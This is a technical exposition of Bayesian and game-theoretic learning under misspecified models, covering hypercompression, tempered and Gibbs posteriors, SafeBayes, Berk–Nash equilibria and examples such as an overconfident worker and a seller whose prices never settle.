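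In the run that Grünwald and van Ommen plot, the learner's total log loss after about 90 observations was some 30 nats below that of the best hypothesis. They call this *hypercompression*, because log loss also measures how compactly the data could be encoded using the learner's forecasts. It is compatible with the earlier bound, which only limits how much worse than the best hypothesis a Bayesian can do. Any single hypothesis in the class with near-optimal log loss also has near-optimal squared error, but a mixture of hypotheses may not, so the learner can have excellent log loss and still predict Y poorly.

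A lead of 30 nats is also enough to overwhelm a generous prior. If the best hypothesis had started with a prior probability of one half, a rival mixture with that lead would have reduced its probability to about e⁻³⁰, or one in ten trillion.

According to the learner's own beliefs, this should almost never happen. If a hypothesis is drawn from the prior and the data are drawn from that hypothesis, the probability that the mixture beats it by K nats or more is at most e⁻ᴷ. The learner can't check this directly because it doesn't know which hypothesis is best, but it can calculate the *mixability gap*, the posterior average of the individual hypotheses' log losses minus the log loss of their mixture. Grünwald and van Ommen prove that, for countable classes with bounded likelihood ratios and a condition on the prior, a Bayesian expects the total gap to grow very slowly.

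In the tied coin example, the hypotheses are 0.25 and 0.75 and the true bias is 0.5. A learner that assumes one of its hypotheses is true expects a total gap of about 0.7 nats over the infinite sequence. The actual total averages more than 40 nats after 10,000 flips, because the odds keep returning to even and each return adds about 0.14 nats. So a learner that tracks this total can find evidence against its whole class, even though its posterior looks almost certain at most moments.

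### Which conditions fail

Hypercompression on this scale can happen only if some mixture of the hypotheses is closer to the truth than the best single hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "bad" misspecification, and call it "benign" if no mixture is closer. For example, if a coin is fair and the two hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.6 and 0.9, the misspecification is benign, because no mixture of them is closer to the truth than 0.6. The regression is a bad case because each hypothesis assumes the same noise level at every input, while a mixture of them can have noise that varies with the input.

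Bad misspecification causes trouble only when the class of hypotheses is also large. The learner with four coin hypotheses becomes certain of 0.6, even though some mixtures of the four forecast 0.5 exactly, because there are only three alternatives to 0.6.

The regression satisfies the condition on the prior, unlike Diaconis and Freedman's examples, where the prior put too little probability near the truth. But it does not converge at the same pace for all models. At every sample size, some model has enough covariates to pass through all the noisy points with a variance close to zero, and the likelihood of the easy points then has no upper limit. In 2013, De Blasi and Walker gave one of the weakest known sufficient conditions, which requires that for each small distance there is a finite set of hypotheses such that every other hypothesis lies within that Hellinger distance of one of them.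 Such a set exists if the number of covariates has a finite maximum and the coefficients and variances are bounded, but not if there are infinitely many covariates.

The simulations fit this division. *Ridge regression* uses all the covariates at once and shrinks their coefficients towards zero, which a Bayesian does with a normal prior. With a fixed set of 50 covariates, the ridge learner also predicted badly at first and then slowly recovered, because once the noisy points far outnumber the coefficients, no line can pass through them all and a tiny variance no longer fits. Recovery took much longer with 100 covariates. If the number of covariates had no maximum, there would always be a larger model, and the delay might never end. Grünwald and van Ommen say their experiments strongly suggest this last step, but they do not prove it.

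In papers of 2004 and 2007, Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that this failure can be permanent in classification. Their learner has infinitely many hypotheses and sees a mixture of easy and hard cases. Its posterior always puts most of its weight on bad hypotheses, although the ones it favors keep changing. The construction is artificial, but it shows that ample prior weight on the best hypothesis does not guarantee that the posterior will concentrate on it.

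A coin example from Grünwald and van Ommen shows why the number of competing hypotheses matters so much. The two hypotheses are that the coin's bias is 0.2 and that it is 0.8. If the true bias is 0.8, the chance that 0.2 fits the data at least as well as 0.8 after 50 flips is about two in a million. If the true bias is 0.6, 0.8 is still the better hypothesis, but the chance rises to about 10%. Misspecification makes each inferior hypothesis harder to eliminate, and in a very large class some of them will fit the data well by luck at any given time. When the class contains the truth, adding infinitely many larger models to this regression does not prevent convergence.

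### Raising the likelihood to a power

A tempered posterior gives the data less weight:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

A power η of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. For the learner that underestimates its noise, η = ¼ multiplies the posterior variance by four and restores 95% coverage. A single power works here because there is only one parameter. A learner that estimates two means, and assumes a standard deviation of 1 for both when the true standard deviations are 1 and 2, needs a power of 1 for the first and ¼ for the second. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a single power cannot generally correct the uncertainty about all parameters.

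Tempering can also repair the failure in the regression. For each hypothesis, take the ratio of its likelihood to that of the best-fit hypothesis, raise the ratio to the power η, and average it under the true process. Suppose that this average is at most one for every hypothesis:

average under the truth of (likelihood of hypothesis ÷ likelihood of best fit)^η ≤ 1.

Multiplying the true probability density by each hypothesis's powered ratio gives a new set of hypotheses, each with total probability at most one. If the total is less than one, an imaginary outcome that never occurs can take up the rest. The best fit's ratio is one, so its new version is the true process. The new class is therefore correctly specified, and its ordinary posterior is the same as the old class's tempered posterior. Guarantees for correctly specified learners then apply, though the learner needs roughly 1/η times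 as much data.

In the opening example, the average for a hypothesis at distance d from the true mean is exp(2η²d² − ηd²/2), which is at most one exactly when η ≤ ¼. The threshold is therefore ¼, the same power that corrects the interval. For the tied coin, the average is ½(3^η + 3^−η), which exceeds one for every positive η. This is consistent with the earlier finding that no amount of tempering makes that learner settle.

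Calculating the threshold requires the true process. Grünwald proposed an algorithm in 2012, *SafeBayes*, that looks for a suitable power using the data alone:

1. Take a list of candidate powers. In the main regression experiments these were 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on, down to 1/256.
2. For each power, go through the data in order, and before each observation compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
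3. Find the log loss of each hypothesis on the new observation, and average these losses using the tempered posterior as weights.
4. Add up the averages over all observations, and choose the power with the smallest total.

The method works because step 3 averages the losses of individual hypotheses. If the algorithm scored the mixture's forecast instead, it would reward hypercompression and choose a power near 1. Grünwald and van Ommen tried this, and it failed. An average of individual losses cannot be lower in expectation than the loss of the best hypothesis, so it is small only when the posterior puts its weight on hypotheses that predict well on their own.

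In the main experiment, SafeBayes typically chose a power of about 0.4 at 100 observations. It needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error as on the equal-noise data, which is the best one could hope for when half the points carry almost no information. On the equal-noise data it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. Choosing the amount of ridge shrinkage by maximum likelihood failed badly on the unequal-noise data. Choosing it by leave-one-out cross-validation also failed badly with log loss, but worked with squared error.

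Grünwald and van Ommen list gaps in the theory behind SafeBayes in the *Supplementary material* to the 2017 paper. The convergence theorem requires the ratios between likelihoods to be bounded, and they are not when the noise is normal. The theorem also applies to the average of all the posteriors so far instead of the latest one. In addition, the power SafeBayes chooses depends on the order of the data, even when that order is meaningless.

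SafeBayes also isn't designed to produce intervals with correct coverage. Wu and Martin compared four ways of choosing the power, and an algorithm that Syring and Martin had designed for coverage performed best on it. The algorithm adjusts the power until credible intervals from resampled data cover the estimate from the original data at the stated rate. In some of the examples, the misspecification was too severe for any of the four methods to work.

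### What the work of 2026 adds

A power chosen from the data may change as data accumulate, but earlier theory mostly treated it as fixed. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) allows the power to depend on the data in any way. For classes with a fixed, finite number of parameters, it shows that if the power shrinks towards zero more slowly than 1/n, the posterior still approaches a normal curve centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. If the power shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the posterior mean also has the same limiting distribution as that estimate.

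Tempering with power η makes n observations count as about ηn. With 10,000 observations and a power of 1/√n = 0.01, they count as about 100. The prior then pulls the posterior mean by an amount of order 1/100, which is comparable to the estimate's sampling error. A smaller power makes the prior's pull larger than that error.

Ray and colleagues also simulated a regression in which the learner leaves out a relevant covariate. The omission raises the noise variance around the remaining line from 1 to 2, so this is the mild failure from the start of the section. The power that SafeBayes chose appeared to approach a constant, which is safely above both thresholds. Leave-one-out scoring of the mixture's log loss chose a power that was too low, shrinking roughly as 1/n, so the data never overwhelm the prior. The score probably favors a low power because a broad posterior widens the forecasts, which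 makes up for the missing noise. Scoring the mixture also failed in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, but there it chose too high a power. In both cases the score measures how well the mixture forecasts, regardless of how good its hypotheses are.

Another proposal, from Zafar and Nicholls (2024), uses a *posterior predictive check*. The check simulates new datasets from the posterior and computes the share of them that have a lower log-likelihood under the fitted model than the real data. A small share indicates misfit. The proposal chooses the smallest power at which the share is at least 10%.

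Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that this rule cannot work in linear models with normal noise and the usual uninformative priors. If the learner treats the noise variance as known, the power affects neither the fitted line nor the distribution of the simulated noise, so the check gives the same result for every power. For the learner that assumes a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, the check would reject every power, including the ¼ that corrects its intervals. If the learner estimates the variance, the result depends on the power, the sample size and the number of coefficients, but not on the data. The rule then typically picks the smallest power on the list. In Le's simulations, the resulting 90% prediction intervals covered 97% to 99% of outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from other methods.

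Le's theorem covers only one check and doesn't extend to informative priors, such as those in Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments. It also doesn't undermine the mixability gap as a warning sign. But it shows that a diagnostic can look data-driven and still contain no information about the quantity it is supposed to set.

Where the posterior concentrates, tempering by a fixed power does not change which hypothesis it concentrates on. Mildner proves the same for powers that shrink on a preset schedule, for instance when the power times the number of observations grows faster than the logarithm of that number. This is consistent with the large effect of tempering in the regression, because the ordinary posterior had not concentrated there. Tempering can lead a learner to the best-fit hypothesis when Bayes' rule would miss it, but not to a hypothesis that fits better.

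### Changing the destination

To end at a different hypothesis, a learner has to replace log loss with another loss:

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−η × total loss).

With log loss this is the tempered posterior, and with other losses statisticians call it a *Gibbs posterior*. When the posterior concentrates, it does so on the hypothesis with the smallest expected loss, which can be far from the one with the smallest KL divergence.

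Suppose that 95% of measurements scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 5% are recording errors at 20. If a learner assumes normal noise of fixed variance, its estimate converges to the mean of all the data, which is 1. If it uses absolute error as its loss, its estimate converges to the median, about 0.07. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the posterior based on absolute error is formally identical to an ordinary tempered posterior that assumes Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than normal noise. They know of no general way to set up one posterior that finds both the best mean and the best median, so one has to choose beforehand which to predict.

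Jewson argues that log loss is sensitive because it goes to infinity as the probability a hypothesis gives an observation goes to zero. A few extreme observations, or a small change in the assumed tails, can therefore move the best fit a long way. Several alternatives limit this influence by minimising a different measure of distance from the truth. If the class contains the truth, they still find it, though they need more data than log loss would.

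With the new loss, the width of the posterior is again a problem. Doubling the loss halves the posterior's variance without changing the value it converges to, and the definition of a loss does not fix its scale. The learner must therefore set η by some other method before its credible intervals are meaningful.

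## A worker who overrates its own ability

A worker chooses how hard to work, and its choice affects the output from which it learns. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, analyse a worker whose output in each period is

output = (ability + effort) × return + noise.

The return is an unknown constant, and the noise here is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Effort costs half its square, so a worker that is certain of the return believes its best effort is equal to that return. The true return and the worker's true ability are both 1, but the worker is certain that its ability is 2. Its hypotheses cover every positive return, but they all assume an ability of 2, so they are all wrong.

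Suppose the worker starts with the correct belief about the return and so chooses the correct effort, 1. It expects an average output of (2 + 1) × 1 = 3 but gets only 2. Since it never doubts its ability, it blames the return and lowers its estimate of the return to 0.667, because (2 + 1) × 0.667 = 2. An effort of 0.667 now seems best. At that effort the worker expects an average output of 1.778 but gets 1.667, so its estimate falls again, to 0.625. The next estimate is 0.619, and the estimate and the effort both settle at 0.618.

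These steps assume that the worker keeps each effort level until it has learned all it can from that level. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, a worker that updates its belief and adjusts its effort every period reaches the same belief with probability one.

The worker would have done better if it could not adjust its effort. With effort fixed at 1, its estimate of the return would have settled at 0.667, and its average output minus the cost of effort would have been 1.5. When it adjusts its effort, that average falls to 1.427. Heidhues and colleagues call such learning self-defeating.

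The damage can be much larger in other problems. Heidhues and colleagues also consider a policymaker who tries to match a policy to unknown conditions. Output is ability plus conditions, minus a loss that grows with the mismatch between policy and conditions. Suppose each unit of mismatch lowers output by about 0.9 units, and the policymaker overrates their ability by 1. If the policy stayed fixed at the right level, they would come to think conditions about 0.5 units worse than they are. If they can adjust it, they end up about 10 units too pessimistic. Each unit of pessimism lowers the output they expect by 1, but it also leads them to change the policy in a way that lowers actual output by 0.9, so the gap between expected and actual output closes by only 0.1. The policy ends up closer to the right level when mismatch does less harm. If each unit of mismatch lowered output by 0.5, they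 would end up only 2 units too pessimistic.

By contrast, a policymaker who underrates their ability by 1 unit gets more output than expected and becomes too optimistic about conditions. Each unit of excess optimism raises expected output by 1 and lowers actual output by 0.9, closing the gap between them by 1.9. The optimism therefore stops growing at about 0.5 units.

The theory has some laboratory support. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that overconfident subjects formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, and that letting them experiment did not help and sometimes made matters worse.

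### When the best fit depends on behaviour

The worker has *action-dependent data*, so the KL divergence of a hypothesis depends on the action as well as on the hypothesis:

K(hypothesis, action) = KL(true outcomes of the action ‖ outcomes the hypothesis predicts for that action).

For the worker, this is half the squared difference between predicted and actual mean output:

K(return, effort) = ½ × ((2 + effort) × return − (1 + effort))².

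The mismatch between prediction and outcome is zero when the estimated return is (1 + effort)/(2 + effort). The best-fit hypothesis therefore depends on effort, so we cannot use Berk's theorem to identify the limiting belief without knowing the worker's long-run behaviour, which itself depends on its belief.

Esponda and Pouzo dealt with this circularity in 2016 by defining a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. For a single learner, it consists of a probability distribution σ over actions and a belief μ over hypotheses that satisfy two conditions:

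1. Every action to which σ gives positive probability maximises the learner's expected payoff under μ.
2. μ gives probability one to the hypotheses that minimise the average of K(hypothesis, action), with the actions weighted by σ.

For the worker, the first condition requires effort to equal the estimated return, and the second requires the estimate to equal (1 + effort)/(2 + effort). Together they give effort² + effort = 1, whose only positive solution is 0.618.

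At this point the worker predicts a mean output of (2 + 0.618) × 0.618 = 1.618, which equals the actual mean, (1 + 0.618) × 1 = 1.618. The worker is also right about the distribution of the noise, so its hypothesis gives exactly the right distribution of output. Heidhues and colleagues show that the worker's beliefs pass a specification test even with unlimited data. The worker can subtract its predicted mean from each output and compare the remainders with the noise it expected. The two distributions agree in the long run, as the early periods, when effort was still changing, become a vanishing share of the record.

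Output at other effort levels would expose the error. The table compares the truth with the hypothesis the worker settles on (an ability of 2 and a return of 0.618). The last column shows how many periods at each effort level an outsider who starts at even odds would need, on average, to favour the truth by 1000 to 1.

| Effort | Mean output the worker predicts | Actual mean output | Return that would fit | Periods to reach 1000 to 1 |
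|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.236 | 1 | 0.5 | 248 |
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 | never |
| 1 | 1.854 | 2 | 0.667 | 649 |
| 2 | 2.472 | 3 | 0.75 | 50 |

The worker assumes the return is the same at every effort level, but no single return fits all four rows. If the worker alternated between efforts of 0 and 2, its best compromise would be 0.7, which predicts too much output at zero effort and too little at high effort. Bayes' rule would still lead it to 0.7, but a check of its predictions would now fail. The worker doesn't alternate this way because neither effort level is worth choosing under its hypotheses.

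### Why settled behaviour must be an equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo proved that if a learner's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Their 2026 survey sketches the proof for the case where the learner's choices converge to a single action. Nearly all its data then eventually come from that action or ones close to it. An adaptation of Berk's argument shows that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that best fit the data from that action. The learner always chooses an action that is optimal under its current beliefs, and expected payoffs vary continuously with actions and beliefs. The limiting action is therefore optimal under some belief over those best-fit hypotheses. The result holds with probability one under the true process.

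The theorem applies only if behaviour converges, which it need not do. We can show that the worker's behaviour does converge by narrowing the range of its long-run effort in rounds. Whatever the worker does, the best-fitting return lies between 0.5, the best fit at zero effort, and 1, the limit at very high effort, so its effort must end up in that range. Efforts between 0.5 and 1 produce output that best fits returns between 0.6 and 0.667, so long-run effort must lie in that narrower range. The next round narrows it to between 0.615 and 0.625, and further rounds leave only 0.618. Heidhues and colleagues proved convergence in 2018 with this kind of argument.

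The survey describes a general version, *Berk–Nash rationalizability*. An observer starts with all possible actions and keeps only those that are optimal under some belief that best fits data from some mix of those actions. Repeating this step on the remaining actions leaves a set that contains every action the learner takes infinitely often. The set may be large, but it limits long-run behaviour even if that behaviour never settles.

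### Equilibria that a learner may never reach

A learner cannot settle at some Berk–Nash equilibria, so the converse of the theorem is false. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) gives an example with a seller who each period posts a price of 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 to one randomly chosen customer. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller believes they are spread evenly either between 0 and 8 or between 2 and 10.

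The only Berk–Nash equilibrium is a price of 5. At that price half the customers buy, while the seller's two hypotheses predict 37.5% and 62.5%. Both fit equally badly, so a belief in either satisfies the second condition, and a seller certain of the higher range would choose 5. But while the price stays at 5, the seller's confidence swings between the two ranges, as the learner's did with the tied coin. Eventually the seller becomes confident in the lower range, for which the best price is 4, and stops charging 5. The price therefore never converges, even though the equilibrium is unique.

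Fudenberg and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition of equilibrium. They prove that, with finitely many actions and outcomes and a prior that doesn't thin out too fast near any hypothesis, a learner can settle only on an action that is optimal whichever of the hypotheses tied for best fit it comes to believe. (If some tied hypotheses make identical predictions for that action, its data can't distinguish them, so the action need only be optimal under some belief over them.) They call such an equilibrium *uniform*, and *uniformly strict* if its action is the only optimal one under every belief over the tied hypotheses.

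If an equilibrium is uniformly strict, a learner whose prior puts enough weight on hypotheses that nearly match the best fit for the equilibrium action will settle on that action with a probability of at least 99%, or any other chosen level below one. This holds however much the learner cares about future payoffs, and only uniformly strict equilibria have this property.

The proof uses the ratio of the learner's probability for a poorly fitting hypothesis to its probability for a best-fit one. While the learner keeps taking the equilibrium action, a small enough power of this ratio falls on average under the true process. (The condition for successful tempering used the same kind of average.) If the ratio starts very low, it is therefore unlikely ever to rise enough to make another action look better.

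From a more distant starting belief, a learner may have no chance of reaching even a uniformly strict equilibrium. In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a central bank chooses between a floating currency and one pegged to the dollar. Pegging is a uniformly strict equilibrium. It is also much the better policy, because it makes a boom more likely and leads to a speculative attack only 10% of the time. The bank thinks the chance of an attack on a pegged currency is either 10% or 90%. If it starts out confident enough that the chance is 90%, it lets the currency float. It then learns nothing about attacks on a pegged currency, so it never changes its mind and never pegs.

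With a continuum of actions, learners may not settle on an action even if it is the only optimal one under the only best-fit hypothesis. *Convergence in models of misspecified learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2021) studies learners who adjust their spending to the state of the economy without realising that their spending also affects it. The correct belief is an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If good luck makes them slightly too optimistic, they spend more, the economy does better than even their new belief predicts, and they become more optimistic still. With probability one, they settle on a belief that is either too optimistic or too pessimistic.

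In this kind of problem, a belief is stable if outcomes push it back after a small displacement. The overconfident worker's estimate of the return is stable at 0.618, because output is lower than expected when the estimate is above that value, so the estimate falls, and higher than expected when the estimate is below it, so the estimate rises.

### Predicting behaviour when there are several equilibria

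Fudenberg and colleagues describe a learner who chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2 at a task that either succeeds or fails. A success pays an amount equal to the effort, and effort costs half its level. The learner knows this but underestimates how much effort matters:

| Effort | True chance of success | Chance the learner assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 | 1/3 + skill |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 + skill |
| 2 | 9/10 | 2/3 + skill |

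The learner's hypotheses are the possible values of skill, from −1/4 to 1/4.

The best effort, 2, is an equilibrium. A skill of 0.233 exactly fits the 90% success rate at that effort and makes the effort look worthwhile. An effort of 0 is also an equilibrium. A skill of −1/4 exactly fits the success rate there, one in twelve, and implies that an effort of 2 would succeed only 42% of the time, too rarely to justify the effort. Both equilibria are uniformly strict, and in both the learner's forecasts are perfect for the effort it makes.

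Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, from any prior that covers the whole range of skill, the learner has a positive probability of ending at the highest action and also of ending at the lowest. Their proof covers only these two actions, and it relies on more successes always favouring more effort. They prove similar results for learners who think that their actions don't affect outcomes, and for learners who think that each action's results reveal nothing about the other actions, if those learners are patient enough to try actions that might prove better.

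The probability that the learner gives up can be positive but tiny. Suppose the learner cares only about the current payoff and starts with a uniform prior over skill. It works hard as long as its average estimate of skill is above −1/6, and the estimate starts at 0. Since hard work succeeds 90% of the time, the learner gives up only if it fails about five times in a row at the start, which has a probability on the order of one in 100,000. A learner whose first estimate is below −1/6 makes no effort from the start and fails eleven times out of twelve, which tends to confirm its low estimate.

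An observer who knows the learner's hypotheses, its payoffs and the true process can list the behaviours it might settle on. In this example these are efforts of 0 and 2, because an effort of 1 is not optimal at any level of skill. If the learner's beliefs are already concentrated near one of the equilibria, the observer can predict with confidence that the learner will stay there. Otherwise the theorems establish only that an outcome is possible. Its probability depends on the prior and on early luck, and the observer would usually have to simulate the learner to estimate it.

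### Which wrong assumptions survive

None of these learners considers a hypothesis outside its original class. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, ask what happens if a few do. In their model, each generation of a large population fits its hypotheses to the data of the previous generation and acts on the best fit. Hypothesis classes that lead to higher payoffs become more common. The population starts at an equilibrium in which everyone has the same class, and then a small share adopts a wider one. The equilibrium *resists* the change if behaviour can return to where it was.

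An equilibrium resists a wider class of hypotheses if that class doesn't fit the equilibrium data any better. The worker's equilibrium resists every wider class, because its settled hypothesis already fits perfectly. If the worker began to doubt its ability, it would find that every combination with (ability + 0.618) × return = 1.618 fits its past output equally well, including the true values, 1 and 1, and its own, 2 and 0.618. Resistance means only that the error can last. If the doubt led the worker to change its effort, it could begin to tell these combinations apart from its new output.

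When the agent's hypotheses do not perfectly fit the equilibrium data, whether the equilibrium survives a wider class of hypotheses depends on which ones are added. If there are finitely many actions, adding hypotheses very close to the existing ones leaves a uniformly strict equilibrium intact, because the same action remains optimal. With a continuum of actions, a small change in belief usually changes the action slightly, and the wider class can spread if that change raises payoffs.

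Dropping a whole assumption can change behaviour greatly, but not always for the better. Fudenberg and Lanzani give the example of people who choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5 and earn that much on average. The tax rate is one sixth on income up to 5.33 and eleven twelfths on income above that, but they think a single rate applies to all income. They therefore mistake the average rate for the rate on their last earnings, which is much higher, and work too hard. They choose 5, which leaves them about 2.60 after tax and the cost of effort, while 4 would leave them 2.80.

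Now suppose a few of them allow for a tax rate that rises smoothly with income. Their data come from incomes close to the threshold, where the rate jumps, so they conclude that it rises steeply everywhere. They cut their effort to 3 and are left with about 2.50. Their class of hypotheses fits the data better, but they end up with less than the others, so it dies out and the belief in a single rate survives.

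A wider class can also do badly for its own users but help everyone else. If those users try something new, people who kept the old class may learn from the results that another action, which they had already considered possible, is better than their current one. Fudenberg and Lanzani show that some equilibria break down in this way, though uniformly strict ones do not.

Wrong assumptions are harder to sustain when people behave differently from one another. In another of Fudenberg and Lanzani's examples, buyers bid for goods without realising that sellers of better goods ask for more. They bid 2, although a bid of 3 would attract the best goods and earn them more on average. Since nobody bids 3, nobody sees those goods, and buyers who begin to allow for a link between price and quality find nothing that would change their bid. But if tastes differ, the keener buyers bid 3 while the others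 still bid 2, so the data include the best goods. Buyers who allow for the link then discover it, bid 3 whatever their tastes, and earn more than the rest.

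## A seller whose prices never settle

In some problems, no single action is an equilibrium. Yaw Nyarko published the standard example in 1991, and Esponda and Pouzo give a numerical version. A firm is the only seller of a product, and each period it charges either 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so its average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. It should therefore always charge 2.

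The seller believes, correctly, that

average sales = α − β × price.

The seller's hypotheses are pairs of values for α and β. The pair α = 42 and β = 4 fits both prices exactly, but the seller only considers values of α from 33 to 40 and of β from 3 to 3.5. It also assumes that sales vary around their average with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Under any hypothesis, the high price earns more if 10(α − 10β) exceeds 2(α − 2β), which simplifies to α > 12β.

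Suppose the seller has always charged 2. Only one hypothesis in its class, α = 40 and β = 3, predicts the correct average sales of 34 at that price. It also predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100, so the seller switches to 10. If the seller has always charged 10 instead, several hypotheses predict the correct average sales of 2. They all predict sales between 26.8 and 30 at the low price, for revenue of at least 53.6, so the seller switches to 2.

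| Past prices | Best-fit hypothesis | Revenue it predicts at 2 | Revenue it predicts at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | α = 40, β = 3 | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | α = 2 + 10β, β from 3.1 to 3.5 | 53.6 to 60 | 20 |
| 10 in one period out of 36 | α = 40, β = 10/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Truth | α = 42, β = 4 | 68 | 20 |

Each of the two prices generates data that make the other look better. The seller's price never converges, because it could only converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium and neither price is one. Nyarko showed that if one of the seller's hypotheses were correct, the price would converge to the best one.

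### Why the high price appears once in 36 periods

A Berk–Nash equilibrium can also be a mixture of actions. Let f be the share of periods in which the seller charges 10. The seller will mix only if both prices look equally good under the best-fit hypothesis, which requires α = 12β. When f is small, the best fit has α at its upper limit of 40, so β must be 10/3.

With α fixed at 40, the prediction error is 2β − 6 at the low price and 10β − 38 at the high one. The best-fit β minimises

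(1 − f)(2β − 6)² + f(10β − 38)²,

which gives β = (3 + 92f)/(1 + 24f). Setting this equal to 10/3 gives f = 1/36. If the share is smaller, the seller prefers to charge 10, and if it is larger, the seller prefers 2.

In this equilibrium, the seller expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, while the true averages are 34 and 2. These errors cancel in its average revenue. It expects 66.7 at either price, and its actual average is (35 × 68 + 20)/36, also 66.7. This follows from the condition for the best-fit β, which weights each error by the price and how often the seller charges it. If the seller checked only its average revenue, it would find nothing wrong. If it checked each price separately, it would find that sales at the high price average 4.7 units below its expectation, almost five times the standard deviation it assumes. The overconfident worker's settled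 hypothesis, by contrast, passes every such test.

### Replacing a random path with a flow

The calculation finds an equilibrium but does not show that the seller approaches it. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, prove convergence by tracking how often each action occurs instead of the actions themselves. If the share of periods with the high price is f after t periods, charging 10 in the next period raises it by (1 − f)/(t + 1), and charging 2 lowers it by f/(t + 1).

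The next price depends on the seller's belief, which depends on the entire record of noisy sales. Their first theorem shows that, for a learner with finitely many actions, the posterior eventually concentrates, with probability one, on hypotheses whose average KL divergence is nearly the lowest possible, with each action weighted by its frequency so far. This holds whatever rule the learner uses to choose actions, and whether or not the frequencies converge. The noise averages out over time, so the frequencies of past prices alone nearly determine the seller's belief, and usually its next price too.

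The steps in f shrink as t grows, so a smooth path approximates them well. On this path, f changes at the rate

- 1 − f, when f is below 1/36;
- −f, when f is above 1/36;
- anything between these two rates when f is exactly 1/36, where the seller is indifferent.

Mathematicians call such a rule a *differential inclusion*, because at some points it allows a set of rates instead of specifying one. *Stochastic approximation* is the general technique of studying a random process with shrinking steps through a deterministic flow. Time on the flow advances by 1/t in period t, so the total after t periods is roughly the logarithm of t.

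Suppose the seller charges 10 in each of the first 100 periods. According to the flow, it should then charge 2 until about period 3,600, when the share of high prices falls to 1/36. After that, the high price looks better whenever the share drops below 1/36 and the low price looks better whenever it rises above, so the price keeps switching. The share still converges, because a single high price raises it by less than 0.0003 at that point and later ones raise it by even less.

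The flow approximates the seller's path only over limited stretches of flow time, so a complete proof needs one more step. The flow gets close to 1/36 within some fixed time, whatever its starting point. The seller's share is therefore close to 1/36 at the end of each long stretch, and the next stretch starts from there. Repeating this argument shows that the share converges to 1/36 with probability one.

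Since only one hypothesis fits best at that share, the seller's belief also converges, to α = 40 and β = 10/3. An observer can therefore predict the seller's eventual belief, the frequency of each price and the average revenue. The next price is still hard to predict because the seller is almost indifferent between the prices, so a slight change in its estimate can change its choice.

### When even the frequencies keep moving

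Action frequencies don't always converge. In another example from Esponda and colleagues, a learner has three actions and observes three quantities, one for each action. Each action gives its own quantity an average of 1 and the other two an average of 0. The learner thinks its actions don't affect these averages, so its best-fit estimate of each average equals the frequency of the corresponding action.

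The learner's choices rotate with its estimates. For example, if it is certain that the first quantity has the high average, it chooses the second action. The only equilibrium is to take each action a third of the time, but the flow moves away from it and settles into a loop, so the action frequencies and the learner's belief cycle forever. Each cycle takes the same amount of flow time. Because flow time is logarithmic in the number of periods, each cycle lasts a constant factor more periods than the one before. An observer can predict this pattern, but the averages never settle.

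Such circling is impossible if the hypotheses differ in a single parameter, every mix of actions has a unique best fit, and there are finitely many equilibrium beliefs. The best-fit parameter then moves along a line, and Esponda and colleagues prove that the belief converges to one of these equilibrium beliefs.

One example is a learner with two actions, whose average outcomes are 1 and 0. The learner thinks both actions have the same average, and it takes the first only if it believes this average is between 1/3 and 2/3. The best-fit average equals the share of periods in which the learner takes the first action. If this share is below 1/3, it falls towards 0. If it is between 1/3 and 2/3, it rises towards 2/3, and if it is above 2/3, it falls back to 2/3. A share of exactly 1/3 is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one.

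Convergence to an unstable equilibrium is hard to rule out using the flow. Esponda and colleagues argue that the learner's next action would push the frequencies off such an equilibrium, and that a flow starting from the new frequencies would carry them further away. In their 2026 survey, Esponda and Pouzo use a weaker approximation theorem, which only requires the comparison flow to start near the learner's current frequencies. That flow could start at the unstable equilibrium and stay there, so they caution that the theorem alone cannot rule out convergence to it. Other proofs rely on noise to keep the process away from the equilibrium, and in 2025 Murooka and Yamamoto gave conditions for this that cover normally distributed noise.

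The differential inclusion is also hard to solve when there are many actions. In some problems one can follow the best-fit parameters instead of the action frequencies, but this helps much only if there are few parameters.

### Ruling out actions without solving the flow

An observer can avoid these calculations by using Berk–Nash rationalizability, the elimination procedure from the previous section. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) defines the surviving actions as the largest *self-justified* set. A set is self-justified if every action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mix of actions in the set.

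If only one action survives, the learner's behaviour converges to it with probability one. The result extends to several players who learn at the same time. If they all have correct models, every action that survives is also rationalizable in the usual sense of game theory.

The procedure eliminates nothing for Nyarko's seller, because each price is optimal if the data come only from the other. The observer still needs the flow to find the share of 1/36.

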